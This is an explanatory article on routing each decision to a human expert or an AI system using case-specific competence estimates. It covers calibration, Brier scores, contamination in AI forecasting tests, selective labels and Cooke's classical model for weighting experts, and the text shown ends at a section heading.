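# Routing decisions between humans and AI by case-specific estimates of competence

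## What a router does and when it can beat both judges

Either a human expert or an AI system can now make many decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous, a borrower will repay, or a post breaks a platform's rules. Routing means sending each decision to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

Suppose a skin clinic receives photographs of moles, and both a dermatologist and an image classifier can judge whether a photograph shows melanoma. The classifier does well on ordinary dark moles and badly on melanomas that lack pigment. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses nearly this example to show that passing the pale moles to the dermatologist can be the wrong policy. If the dermatologist is even worse than the classifier at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the classifier should keep the case, however uncertain its output. The clinic therefore needs to compare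 the classifier's uncertainty with the dermatologist's record on the same kind of mole before deciding which of them should judge it.

A *judge* is anyone or anything that answers the question, such as a dermatologist, a classifier or a crowd of volunteers. A *case* is a single decision, such as one photograph, one loan application or one forecasting question. A *competence estimate* is an estimated probability that a given judge is right on a given case or kind of case. A *router* is a rule or model that chooses, before anyone knows the outcome, which judge decides a case. It can be a line in a clinic's protocol ("pale lesions go to the doctor") or a trained neural network. In its simplest form, it compares two competence estimates and gives the case to the judge with the higher one.

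### Three ways to join a human and an AI system

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic arrangements between a human and an AI system. In the most common, advice, the AI system offers an answer and the human decides, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the software's output in view. In combination, a formula or another model merges the two answers into one. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. In delegation, or routing, each case goes to only one judge, as when an online platform has a model remove the plainly prohibited posts and people handle the ambiguous ones. Machine-learning researchers call it *deferral* when the AI system passes a case to a human instead of deciding it.

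These arrangements differ in how much work people do and who makes the decision. Advice saves little labour, because the human still looks at every case, and its value depends on how well the human tells good advice from bad. Combination needs an answer from both the human and the model in every case. Delegation needs only one, which is its main attraction, but it also moves authority to the model. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) points out that the human has no part in the cases the model keeps.

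Delegating each case to one judge also loses information that the two judgments carry together. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) gives an example with two experts who only ever state 25% or 75% as the probability of some event. Each is calibrated, meaning that the event happens 25% of the time after a "25%" and 75% of the time after a "75%", so following either expert alone gives the right prediction 75% of the time. But the event happens exactly when the two experts state the same number, so anyone who hears both can predict it perfectly. Consulting only one expert per case would never reveal this pattern. Real pairs of judges are unlikely to fit together this neatly, but the example shows that choosing the better judge is a different aim from making the best use of both.

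### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

A competence estimate is a forecast of the probability that a particular judge will get a particular case right. Meteorologists worked out long ago how to grade probability forecasts, such as those for rain.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which events occur. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance and on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. DeGroot called the expert who only repeats the prior probability "the useless forecaster". A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is also perfectly calibrated. The two differ in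 *informativeness* (also called sharpness or refinement), which is how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra showing that a forecaster with no knowledge of weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

The usual remedy is a score that rewards both qualities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

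Brier score = (p − y)²

Averaged over many forecasts it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time), so lower is better. The constant 30% forecaster scores 0.7² = 0.49 on the three wet days in ten and 0.3² = 0.09 on the seven dry ones, an average of 0.21. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared this constant forecast with a real forecaster's ten forecasts over a period with just that much rain. The real forecaster scored 0.095. (Brier printed 0.42 and 0.19, because the original formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain" and so doubles every figure.)

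Foster and Hart show how the Brier score splits into the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Days with the same forecast go into one bin, labelled with that forecast. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each bin's label and how often it rained on the days in that bin. The refinement part is the average variance of the weather inside the bins. For the constant forecaster the split is 0 plus 0.21, because the label is right but the bin mixes rainy and dry days. A forecaster who says 75% on days when it always rains and 25% on days when it never does has a calibration part of 0.0625 and a refinement part of 0, because the sorting is perfect and only the labels are wrong. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can correct those labels, but relabelling cannot reduce the constant forecaster's refinement part, because all the days would still be in one bin.

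The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it vanishes when p = q. The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score, because someone who believes in a 30% chance of rain minimises their expected penalty by saying 0%. Judges scored this way learn to exaggerate, which matters a good deal if a router will rely on their stated confidence.

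### A thousand cases

Suppose a human and an AI system can each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases of two recognisable types. The human is right 85% of the time on both types. The AI system is right 95% of the time on the 600 type A cases and 70% of the time on the 400 type B cases.

| Who decides | Right on type A (600) | Right on type B (400) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 570 | 280 | 850 |
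| Human alone | 510 | 340 | 850 |
| Router: A to the AI system, B to the human | 570 | 340 | 910 |

The two judges have the same overall accuracy, but a router that recognises the types of case gets 60 more cases right than either judge alone. This cuts the errors from 150 to 90 without any improvement in either judge. The human also handles only 400 cases instead of 1,000.

The 60 extra cases all come from disagreements, because when both judges give the same answer it doesn't matter which of them decides. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general result for yes-or-no questions. If the final decision follows the judges whenever they agree, it beats both of them if and only if it is right more often than not both when it sides with the human against the AI system and when it sides with the AI system against the human.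 In the example, if the judges' errors are independent within each type, the router sides with the AI system in about 112 type A disagreements and is right in about 86 of them and wrong in 26, a surplus of 60. On type B it sides with the human in 144 disagreements and is right in 102 and wrong in 42, again a surplus of 60.

### The two conditions for a gain

A router can beat both judges only if each judge is better than the other on some type of case. If the human in the example were right on only 65% of type B, the human alone would get 770 cases right. The AI system would then be better on both types, so the best router would send it every case and get 850 right, the same as the AI system alone. With independent errors, the human would still be right on roughly 100 of the 150 cases that the AI system gets wrong. But a router that sees only the type can't distinguish those cases from others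 of the same type, and on each type the AI system is more likely to be right.

The other condition is that the difference must be visible before the decision. Without the type labels, each judge in the original example appears to have an 85% chance of being right on every case, and any way of dividing the cases that ignores type gets 850 right on average. A competence estimate of 85% is perfectly calibrated for both judges, but it is as little use as the constant rain forecast. Taking type into account improves the Brier score only slightly. Stating 85% for the AI system on every case scores 0.1275, while stating 95% on type A and 70% on type B scores 0.1125. The whole gain of 60 cases depends on that 0.015 difference, so a small improvement in the score of a competence estimate can matter more than it looks.

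Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router working from calibrated estimates makes the fewest possible errors exactly when its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from the rest. The router has to identify the more accurate judge for each case, but it doesn't have to estimate exactly how accurate each one is. Often the router can't identify the better judge, because the human uses information that the system doesn't have. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on a set of similar-looking photographs. A dermatologist is right 95% of the time with patients she has treated for years and 55% of the time with strangers, and half the patients are strangers. A router that has only the photographs would use her average accuracy, 75%, and send every case to the classifier. Sending her the patients she knows and leaving the strangers to the classifier would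 raise accuracy from 80% to 87.5%.

In the clinic, this is easy to fix by adding "known patient" to the router's inputs. The general problem is harder to fix. If an AI system already made the best possible use of the recorded data, a human could beat it only by using other information, which the router also lacks. Today's systems fall short of that ideal to varying degrees, so there is usually some difference in competence that the router can detect from the data and use. That difference should shrink as AI systems improve.

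The two judges could get more than 910 cases right between them, depending on how much their errors overlap. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives a simple illustration with two judges who are each 70% accurate. If they judge everything alike, they stay at 70% as a pair, but if their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 91% of cases. In the thousand-case example, at least one judge is right on 910 cases if the errors overlap as much as they can, and on about 978 if they are independent. Routing by type gets 910 right either way, and getting more right would require finer information about individual cases. In counts that Campagner and colleagues report from a study of colorectal endoscopy, the endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time and the AI tool 73%. At least one of the two was right in about 87% of readings, and the endoscopists' final decisions,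 made after seeing the tool's advice, were right 80% of the time.

All the figures for the router assume that its competence estimates are correct. If they are, the router does at least as well on average as the better judge, because it could send every case to that judge. This guarantee fails when estimates are wrong, and with enough wrong estimates the router does worse than either judge alone.

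### Where the methods come from

This problem draws on three lines of work. The first, structured expert judgment, grew out of nuclear safety, where a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found large differences between experts and no obvious way to decide whom to believe. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the answer to a 1988 proposal by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, which became the "classical model". It scores experts on seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not, and weights the experts by their scores. Colson and Cooke's review of 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 shows why this is needed, since fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The second line, work on crowds, began with equal weights, when Francis Galton found in 1907 that a plain average of many people's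 guesses beat the individual guesses. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, follow this work through Stone's unequal weights in 1961 and Bates and Granger's error-minimising weights in 1969. They describe the improvement over equal weights as marginal, a less favourable assessment than Colson and Cooke's. The third and most recent line is machine learning. Older systems could abstain at a fixed penalty per abstention, and Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the human's actual error on the case, which turned abstaining into deferring. Recent work has begun to combine these lines. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) scores language models on seed questions and weights their answers much as the classical model weights human experts.

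## Choosing test cases and collecting both judges' answers

Every competence estimate comes from a record of past answers that somebody has marked. If the record overstates one judge's competence, the router will send that judge too many cases, and the error may not show in the scores.

### Four types of seed question

The classical model scores experts on seed questions, which *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) classifies by domain and by when the answer becomes available. A seed question can come from the same domain as the real questions or from an adjacent one. It is a prediction if the answer will come out only after the experts have replied, and a retrodiction if the answer already exists but the experts haven't seen it.

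| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent domain | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

Suppose the real question is what share of Europe's children will be unvaccinated in 2030. In November 2019, an analyst could ask experts for the shares from 2015 to 2018, knowing that the World Health Organization would publish them in December. These count as same-domain predictions, even though the years have passed, because the experts can't look up the figures. Confidential reports on Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces can supply same-domain retrodictions if the real question concerns those provinces, but only adjacent ones if it concerns the whole European Union. Sometimes only adjacent questions are available. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, analysts asked about the same parasite in another species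 and a related parasite in the same species.

Predictions rank higher because nobody can look up or remember the answer. Questions from the same domain rank higher because, as Hanea and Nane say, researchers don't yet know how well expertise carries over to neighbouring subjects. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who did well at giving ranges for single quantities tended to do badly at judging how quantities depend on each other. The skin clinic should therefore test its dermatologist and its classifier on photographs like those the router will handle, with the same answer options, rather than on a written dermatology exam, which would be poor evidence for either of them.

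The experts must not learn the answers in advance. Specialists who help write the seed questions cannot serve as experts, and any background reading must leave out the answers. If the seeds are retrodictions and the experts work remotely, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator to go through the seeds with each expert on a video call. Predictions don't need this supervision. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), analysts usually take seeds from the same measurement campaign as the real questions. This keeps the seeds relevant but can make their answers rise and fall together.

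### Answers the AI system may already have seen

Retrodictions are a much riskier choice for an AI system than for a human, because a facilitator can sit with a human expert but nobody can supervise a language model's training after the fact. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank and has to say whether inflation will rise. The model may not need to infer anything from the statement, because its training data include commentary from 2022. An AI system's test cases should therefore come after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

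Developers' stated cutoffs are only a rough guide. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, though they add that it could have guessed, since newspapers were discussing the visit in October. The model's release date is a safe limit, because most developers don't alter a model's weights after release. A less strict alternative is to allow a few months after the stated cutoff.

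In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) give an example of careful collection. They asked four language models for probabilities on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already forecast. Each model's cutoff had to fall at least 31 days before the forecast date, which is stricter than requiring it to fall before the outcome. Where a developer gave only a month, they assumed the last day of that month. The models saw the question, the date and the rules for settling it, but not the existing forecast, and they had no search tool. The researchers logged the model's identifier and a fingerprint of the prompt for every answer. They took the same care with the existing forecasts, using the last market price at or before the forecast date and economic figures as first available then, without later revisions. They still warn that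 contamination can't be ruled out when forecasts are generated after the event.

An analyst cannot detect contamination just by checking whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later periods, and the paper also proves that scores alone cannot separate this advantage from leaked answers. An analyst needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes, or a sudden jump in performance exactly at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found one such jump, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

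Even a partial leak can greatly lower a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose a leaked hint moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the estimate the model would give without it to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times as large, so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times as large. A hint that moves the forecast halfway therefore cuts the score by 75%. Zhang and Stadie also trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, leaving the outcomes in for one copy and removing them for the other. With 64 documents per question, the leak improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This pattern is especially bad for routing, because contamination makes the AI system look competent on the very cases it should pass to someone else.

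Each new version of a model therefore counts as a new judge. Its training cutoff is usually later, so its training data may include cases that were a fair test of its predecessor, and it may err on different cases. The prompt, tools and settings are also part of the judge. Even when all of these are fixed, its answers to the same case can vary. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that sorts patients' home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. The agent ran five times on each of 100 readings, and all five runs agreed on 83.

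### Search tools and hindsight

An AI system that will search the web in daily use should be able to search in the test too, but the results can then reveal information from after the test's cutoff date. Most test designs rely on the search engine's date filter to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled questions each and found pervasive leakage, partly because websites update pages without changing the date. The ranking of results also leaks later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only with the pandemic.

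*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three safeguards to the date filter: a language model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on the other data tools, and a block on sites that publish the outcomes. Frozen, time-stamped copies of the web are safer. Hospital records can be restricted by time in a similar way. In Kim and colleagues' test, every request for patient data included the time of the original reading, so the agent received only data that existed at that time.

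The choice of questions can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", a question asked in 2021 and used in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been settled in time for the test. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and 10% in another had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by including only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the marking date. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, since they tend to be about oddly specific things that did happen.

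A live test avoids all of these problems. Both judges answer cases whose outcomes are not yet known, and the analyst waits for the outcomes. This can take years for geopolitical forecasts, but the wait would be much shorter for a skin clinic that sends suspicious moles for biopsy.

### Keeping each judge from seeing the other's answer

Tiwari and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time showing the models the existing forecast. The models became more accurate, with their average Brier score falling from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but the value they added to the existing forecast fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Added value here means the largest possible improvement in the existing forecast's Brier score from shifting that forecast by a fixed fraction of its distance from the model's answer. The correlation between the two forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the average gap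 between them shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points. Tiwari and colleagues think these results are consistent with the models imitating the existing forecast but don't prove it.

A router can only gain from cases on which the judges disagree, so showing the models the forecast would make routing less useful by reducing disagreement, even though it would improve the models' accuracy. A judge who has seen the other's answer also gets credit for the other's knowledge, which distorts the competence estimate. The judges are independent only in the sense that each answers without seeing the other's answer. Their errors may still coincide if both find the same photographs hard.

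Hiding the human forecast from a language model may not be enough. Many test questions come from public forecasting platforms, where people have often been betting and explaining their reasoning for years. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that appears to match human forecasters on such questions may have copied their forecasts from its training data.

Human experts influence each other too, so the classical model elicits their answers individually. When the second judge is an AI system, it is good to collect two answers from the human. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays. In the sessions with AI help, each student recorded a diagnosis and a confidence rating before the software displayed its result, and could then revise the diagnosis. The first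 answer measures how the human performs alone, and the second measures how the human performs with advice. If a clinic's doctors will see the AI system's output on the cases it passes to them, the router needs an estimate of the doctors' competence with that advice.

### What counts as the right answer

A forecast can be checked against the event, although someone still has to record the outcome correctly. Many medical cases never have a clear outcome, and the usual substitute is the majority opinion of a panel of experts. This favours the panel's members if each is scored against a majority that includes their own vote. Suppose three doctors each answer yes or no by tossing a coin. Each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because a doctor is outvoted only when both others give the opposite answer. An AI system that also tossed a coin would agree with the majority 50% of the time.

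Kim and colleagues removed this advantage. Three of their six clinicians rated each reading. They scored each clinician's rating against those of the other two, and scored the AI agent against the same standard. The agent caught 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians 60.0%. However, the agent could search the full patient record while the clinicians worked from prepared summaries, and Kim and colleagues work for the company that built the agent.

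If the majority is wrong, a judge who is right gets marked wrong. In 17 cases the agent had rated a reading at least two levels more urgent than the majority did. Two physicians reviewed these apparent false alarms and agreed with the agent in 88–94% of them. Such reviews should cover disagreements in both directions, since re-examining only one judge's apparent errors would bias the comparison in that judge's favor.

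The worst standard is one that shares the AI system's mistakes. Baltay and colleagues' software had learned from the labels of a public X-ray repository. When they scored the students against that repository's labels, AI help raised accuracy significantly, from 60.4% to 65.3%. They then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the 50 images afresh. This panel found 23 of them indeterminate, and on the other 27 the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The new standard is also open to doubt, because the three graders often disagreed before they discussed the images. But the comparison shows that changing the standard can remove an apparent benefit. An analyst who doubts a standard should score both judges under more than one, and keep ambiguous cases separate instead of labelling them yes or no.

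### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was legitimate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where courts observe reoffending only among the defendants they release.

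Suppose a loan officer and an AI system each assess 1,000 applications, and the bank follows the officer's decisions. They agree on approving 600 and refusing 200. The officer approves another 100 that the AI system would refuse, and 70 of these borrowers repay, so the officer is right in 70 of these cases and the AI system in 30. The AI system would have approved the remaining 100, which the officer refused. If 80 of those applicants would have repaid, the AI system was right more often over all 200 disagreements, by 110 to 90. But the bank observes repayment only on loans it made, so it sees only the 100 disagreements in which the officer was right more often. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate lending algorithms are for applicants in general.

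There are partial remedies. Leitão and colleagues suggest filling in the missing outcome where experts agree on it, or comparing judges by how many cases each refuses and how many bad ones still get through. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, train a model to predict the missing outcomes. In partly simulated settings, their lending policy did about as well as one with access to every true outcome. In real use, the model would have to predict accurately for applicants unlike those it was trained on. The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applications the bank would otherwise refuse. This costs the bank money in bad loans, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random for the same purpose.

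A router can create this problem. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), only a completed expert review reveals whether the AI was right, so accepted AI answers produce no feedback. The record then grows only with cases where the router had low confidence in the AI. Sending a random sample of the other cases for expert review would fill the gap.

### Getting by with fewer expert answers

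A human can't answer thousands of test cases as easily as an AI system can, yet standard methods for training a deferral rule require a human answer to every training case. Leitão and colleagues object that fraud analysts may review only the hardest purchases, about 5% of the total. A model trained on those reviews to predict analysts' answers could not safely fill in the missing answers for ordinary purchases.

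Two papers from October 2025 try to reduce the demand. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases whose true answers are already known and consults at most one expert on each. Its algorithm picks an expert at random, then decides at random whether to ask. It is more likely to ask when the routing rules still under consideration differ more over sending that case to that expert. The algorithm weights each answer by one divided by its chance of being collected, so an answer with a one-in-five chance counts five times. This weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. The fraud analysts' reviews can be corrected in this way only if someone has recorded the chance that each review would be collected.

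The method matched the accuracy of asking every expert about every case, with roughly 35–40% of the expert answers on two-class data and under 30% on data with more classes. Much of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per case, so a clinic with one dermatologist would save less. This limit alone halves the number of answers when there are two experts and cuts it to under 4% when there are 26, as in one of the datasets.

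*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed by generating the missing ones. A network trained on a small sample of an expert's past answers predicts whether that expert would be right on each remaining image, and generates an answer to match. The method then trains a router on these generated answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 100 real answers per expert gave a combined accuracy of about 89%, close to the result with complete answers. The classifier alone reached 76.3% and the experts alone 82%. With much weaker experts, who knew only two of the ten classes, the combined system did worse than the classifier alone.

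Both teams used simulated experts who were more consistent than real ones. Ramgolam and colleagues' experts were always right on the classes they knew and always wrong on the others, and the method depends on this kind of consistency in its small starting sample. A real dermatologist recognises some unpigmented melanomas and misses others that look much the same, so a clinic will probably need more than 100 answers.

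## Scoring and weighting judges with the classical model

After marking the seed questions, an analyst has to decide how much to trust each judge. For uncertain quantities, such as how much a melting ice sheet will add to sea level, the analyst can use Roger Cooke's classical model. It combines all the answers, weighted by the judges' scores on the seed questions, rather than picking one judge for each question. Sometimes one judge gets all the weight, which is the same as sending that judge every question.

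### Statistical accuracy

For each question, a judge states three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The judge sees a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second (the median) and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Over many seeds, the true values should fall into the bins in about those proportions.

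Statistical accuracy measures how closely they do. If N is the number of seeds, sₖ the share of true values that fell into bin k and pₖ that bin's probability, the test statistic is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The sum is the *relative entropy* of the observed shares with respect to the stated probabilities. It is zero if the two match exactly and grows as they move apart. If the judge's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent of each other, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the p-value, meaning the chance that a judge whose quantiles are right would get a T at least this large through bad luck. A score near 1 indicates a good match, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

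Suppose judges A and B each answer ten seeds.

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistic T | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

For judge A, the two outer bins add 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139 and the two inner bins add 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. Multiplying the total by 2N = 20 gives 0.89. Judge B's ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile should have missed about one true value in ten, but they missed six. (Hanea and Nane use the same two records and put B's score in the order of 0.01, but their formula gives 0.0018.)

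No judge can score above 0.83 on ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half a question in some bins, and a score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. Scores are comparable only between judges who answered the same number of seeds. If A had kept the same proportions over 20 seeds, T would have doubled and the score would have dropped to 0.62, since the same mismatch is stronger evidence of poor calibration with more data. The chi-square curve also fits poorly with only ten seeds, and Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into small differences between scores.

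### Information

A judge can avoid misses by stating ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore rewards concentrated answers. For one question it is

Information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of a background range that bin k covers. The analyst usually takes the smallest range that contains every judge's quantiles and the true value, if it is known, and extends it by 10% at each end. For percentages, the range can simply be 0 to 100. If the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts measure the bins on a logarithmic scale.

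Suppose a judge gives 40, 50 and 60 as the quantiles of an unknown percentage. The bins cover 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of the range, and the score is about 1.15. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score only 0.55, so doubling the width of the judge's range roughly halves the information. A wide range can still score well if much of the probability is concentrated in a small part of it. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, an expert who states 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, because 45% of the probability sits between 15 and 17. A judge's information score is the average over the seeds. It depends partly on the other judges, since one extreme answer widens the background range and makes everyone else's answers look more concentrated.

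### Why accuracy dominates

The model multiplies the two scores:

Combined score = statistical accuracy × information

A judge whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets zero. The others receive weights in proportion to their combined scores.

Suppose judge A has an information score of 1 and judge B has a score of 2, and the cut-off excludes neither. A's combined score is 0.83 and B's is 0.0036, so A gets 99.6% of the weight. B would have to be about 460 times as informative as A to get equal weight. In practice, according to Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, information scores typically differ by a factor of only about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude.

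This imbalance is deliberate. Anyone can raise their information score by narrowing their ranges, so a model that gave the two scores similar influence would reward overconfidence, which is already common among experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three-quarters of 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. The information score mainly affects the relative weights of judges with similar accuracy.

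A study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe in the review, shows both effects. Nine experts estimated quantities such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, before the official figures came out. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to less than two in a billion. The least accurate expert was the most informative but received no weight. Only two experts received any weight, and one had a statistical accuracy nearly five times the other's (0.454 against 0.097). That expert gave less concentrated answers, however, and so received only 65% of the weight, against 35% for the other.

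### Choosing the cut-off and pooling the answers

The cut-off is part of what makes honest answers the best strategy in the long run. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, explain that the theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't determine its value. Analysts choose it by trial, starting low enough to keep every judge and raising it past one judge's accuracy score at a time until only the most accurate judge remains. At each step they pool the remaining judges' answers and score the pool on the seeds as if it were another judge. They then keep the cut-off that gave the pool the highest combined score.

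The pool is a weighted average of the judges' probability distributions. If judge i gives probability Fᵢ(x) to the true value being at most x, and has weight wᵢ, then the pool gives

F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

The model completes each distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. In an example from Hanea and Nane, three experts answer a percentage question. The first gives 5, 15 and 25, the second gives 40, 50 and 60, and the third gives 70, 85 and 90. Their weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively. The weighted pool gives a 77% chance that the true value is at most 25, compared with 33% under equal weights.

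Averaging experts' quantiles is common and easier than pooling their distributions, but it can produce absurd results. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider practically impossible. In a real example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the correct answer of 200.

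Over 570 such predictions, the average of the medians typically had errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted pool's and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted pool's. These ratios imply that the equally weighted pool's errors were about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the improvement in these single best guesses therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which needs no seed questions.

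The optimised pool often relies on very few people. In 15 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's review, a single expert received all the weight. Experts with no weight still matter a little, because their answers help set the background range. In one study of ice sheets, removing one such expert lowered the pool's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

Pooling the best judges can also make the result worse. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the highest possible accuracy on 13 seeds, but pooling them gave a worse result than the best experts achieved alone. Leaving out one particular expert of the three solved the problem. They suspect that the cause was correlation between the experts' answers, which the individual scores don't measure.

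### Item-specific weights

So far, each judge's weight has been the same for every question. The model also has a version with *item-specific weights*, in which a judge's weight can vary by question. The analyst still uses each judge's statistical accuracy from the seeds, but multiplies it by the judge's information score on the current question instead of their average score over the seeds. This works for questions whose answers are unknown, because the information score can be calculated without the true value.

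Suppose two judges are equally accurate on the seed questions. On one question, the first judge states 40, 50 and 60, and the second states 30, 50 and 70. Their information scores are 1.15 and 0.55, so the first gets about 68% of the weight. If the second judge gives the narrower range on the next question, the second gets more weight. Judges can therefore lower their own weight on questions they know less about by giving wider ranges.

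The method treats a narrow answer as a sign of knowledge, without testing whether a judge's narrow answers deserve more trust than the wide ones. A judge who is overconfident on one topic and too cautious on another might still have true values fall into the four bins in the right proportions overall. Item-specific weights would then give this judge the most influence on the topic where the judge is overconfident. The skin clinic has the same problem if its classifier gives confident but wrong answers on pale melanomas.

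The evidence mildly favours item-specific weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared them with fixed weights in the same 33 studies. Item-specific weights had the higher combined score in 14 studies and the lower in 6, and they tied in 13. But these scores were calculated on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

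### How well the weights work on new questions

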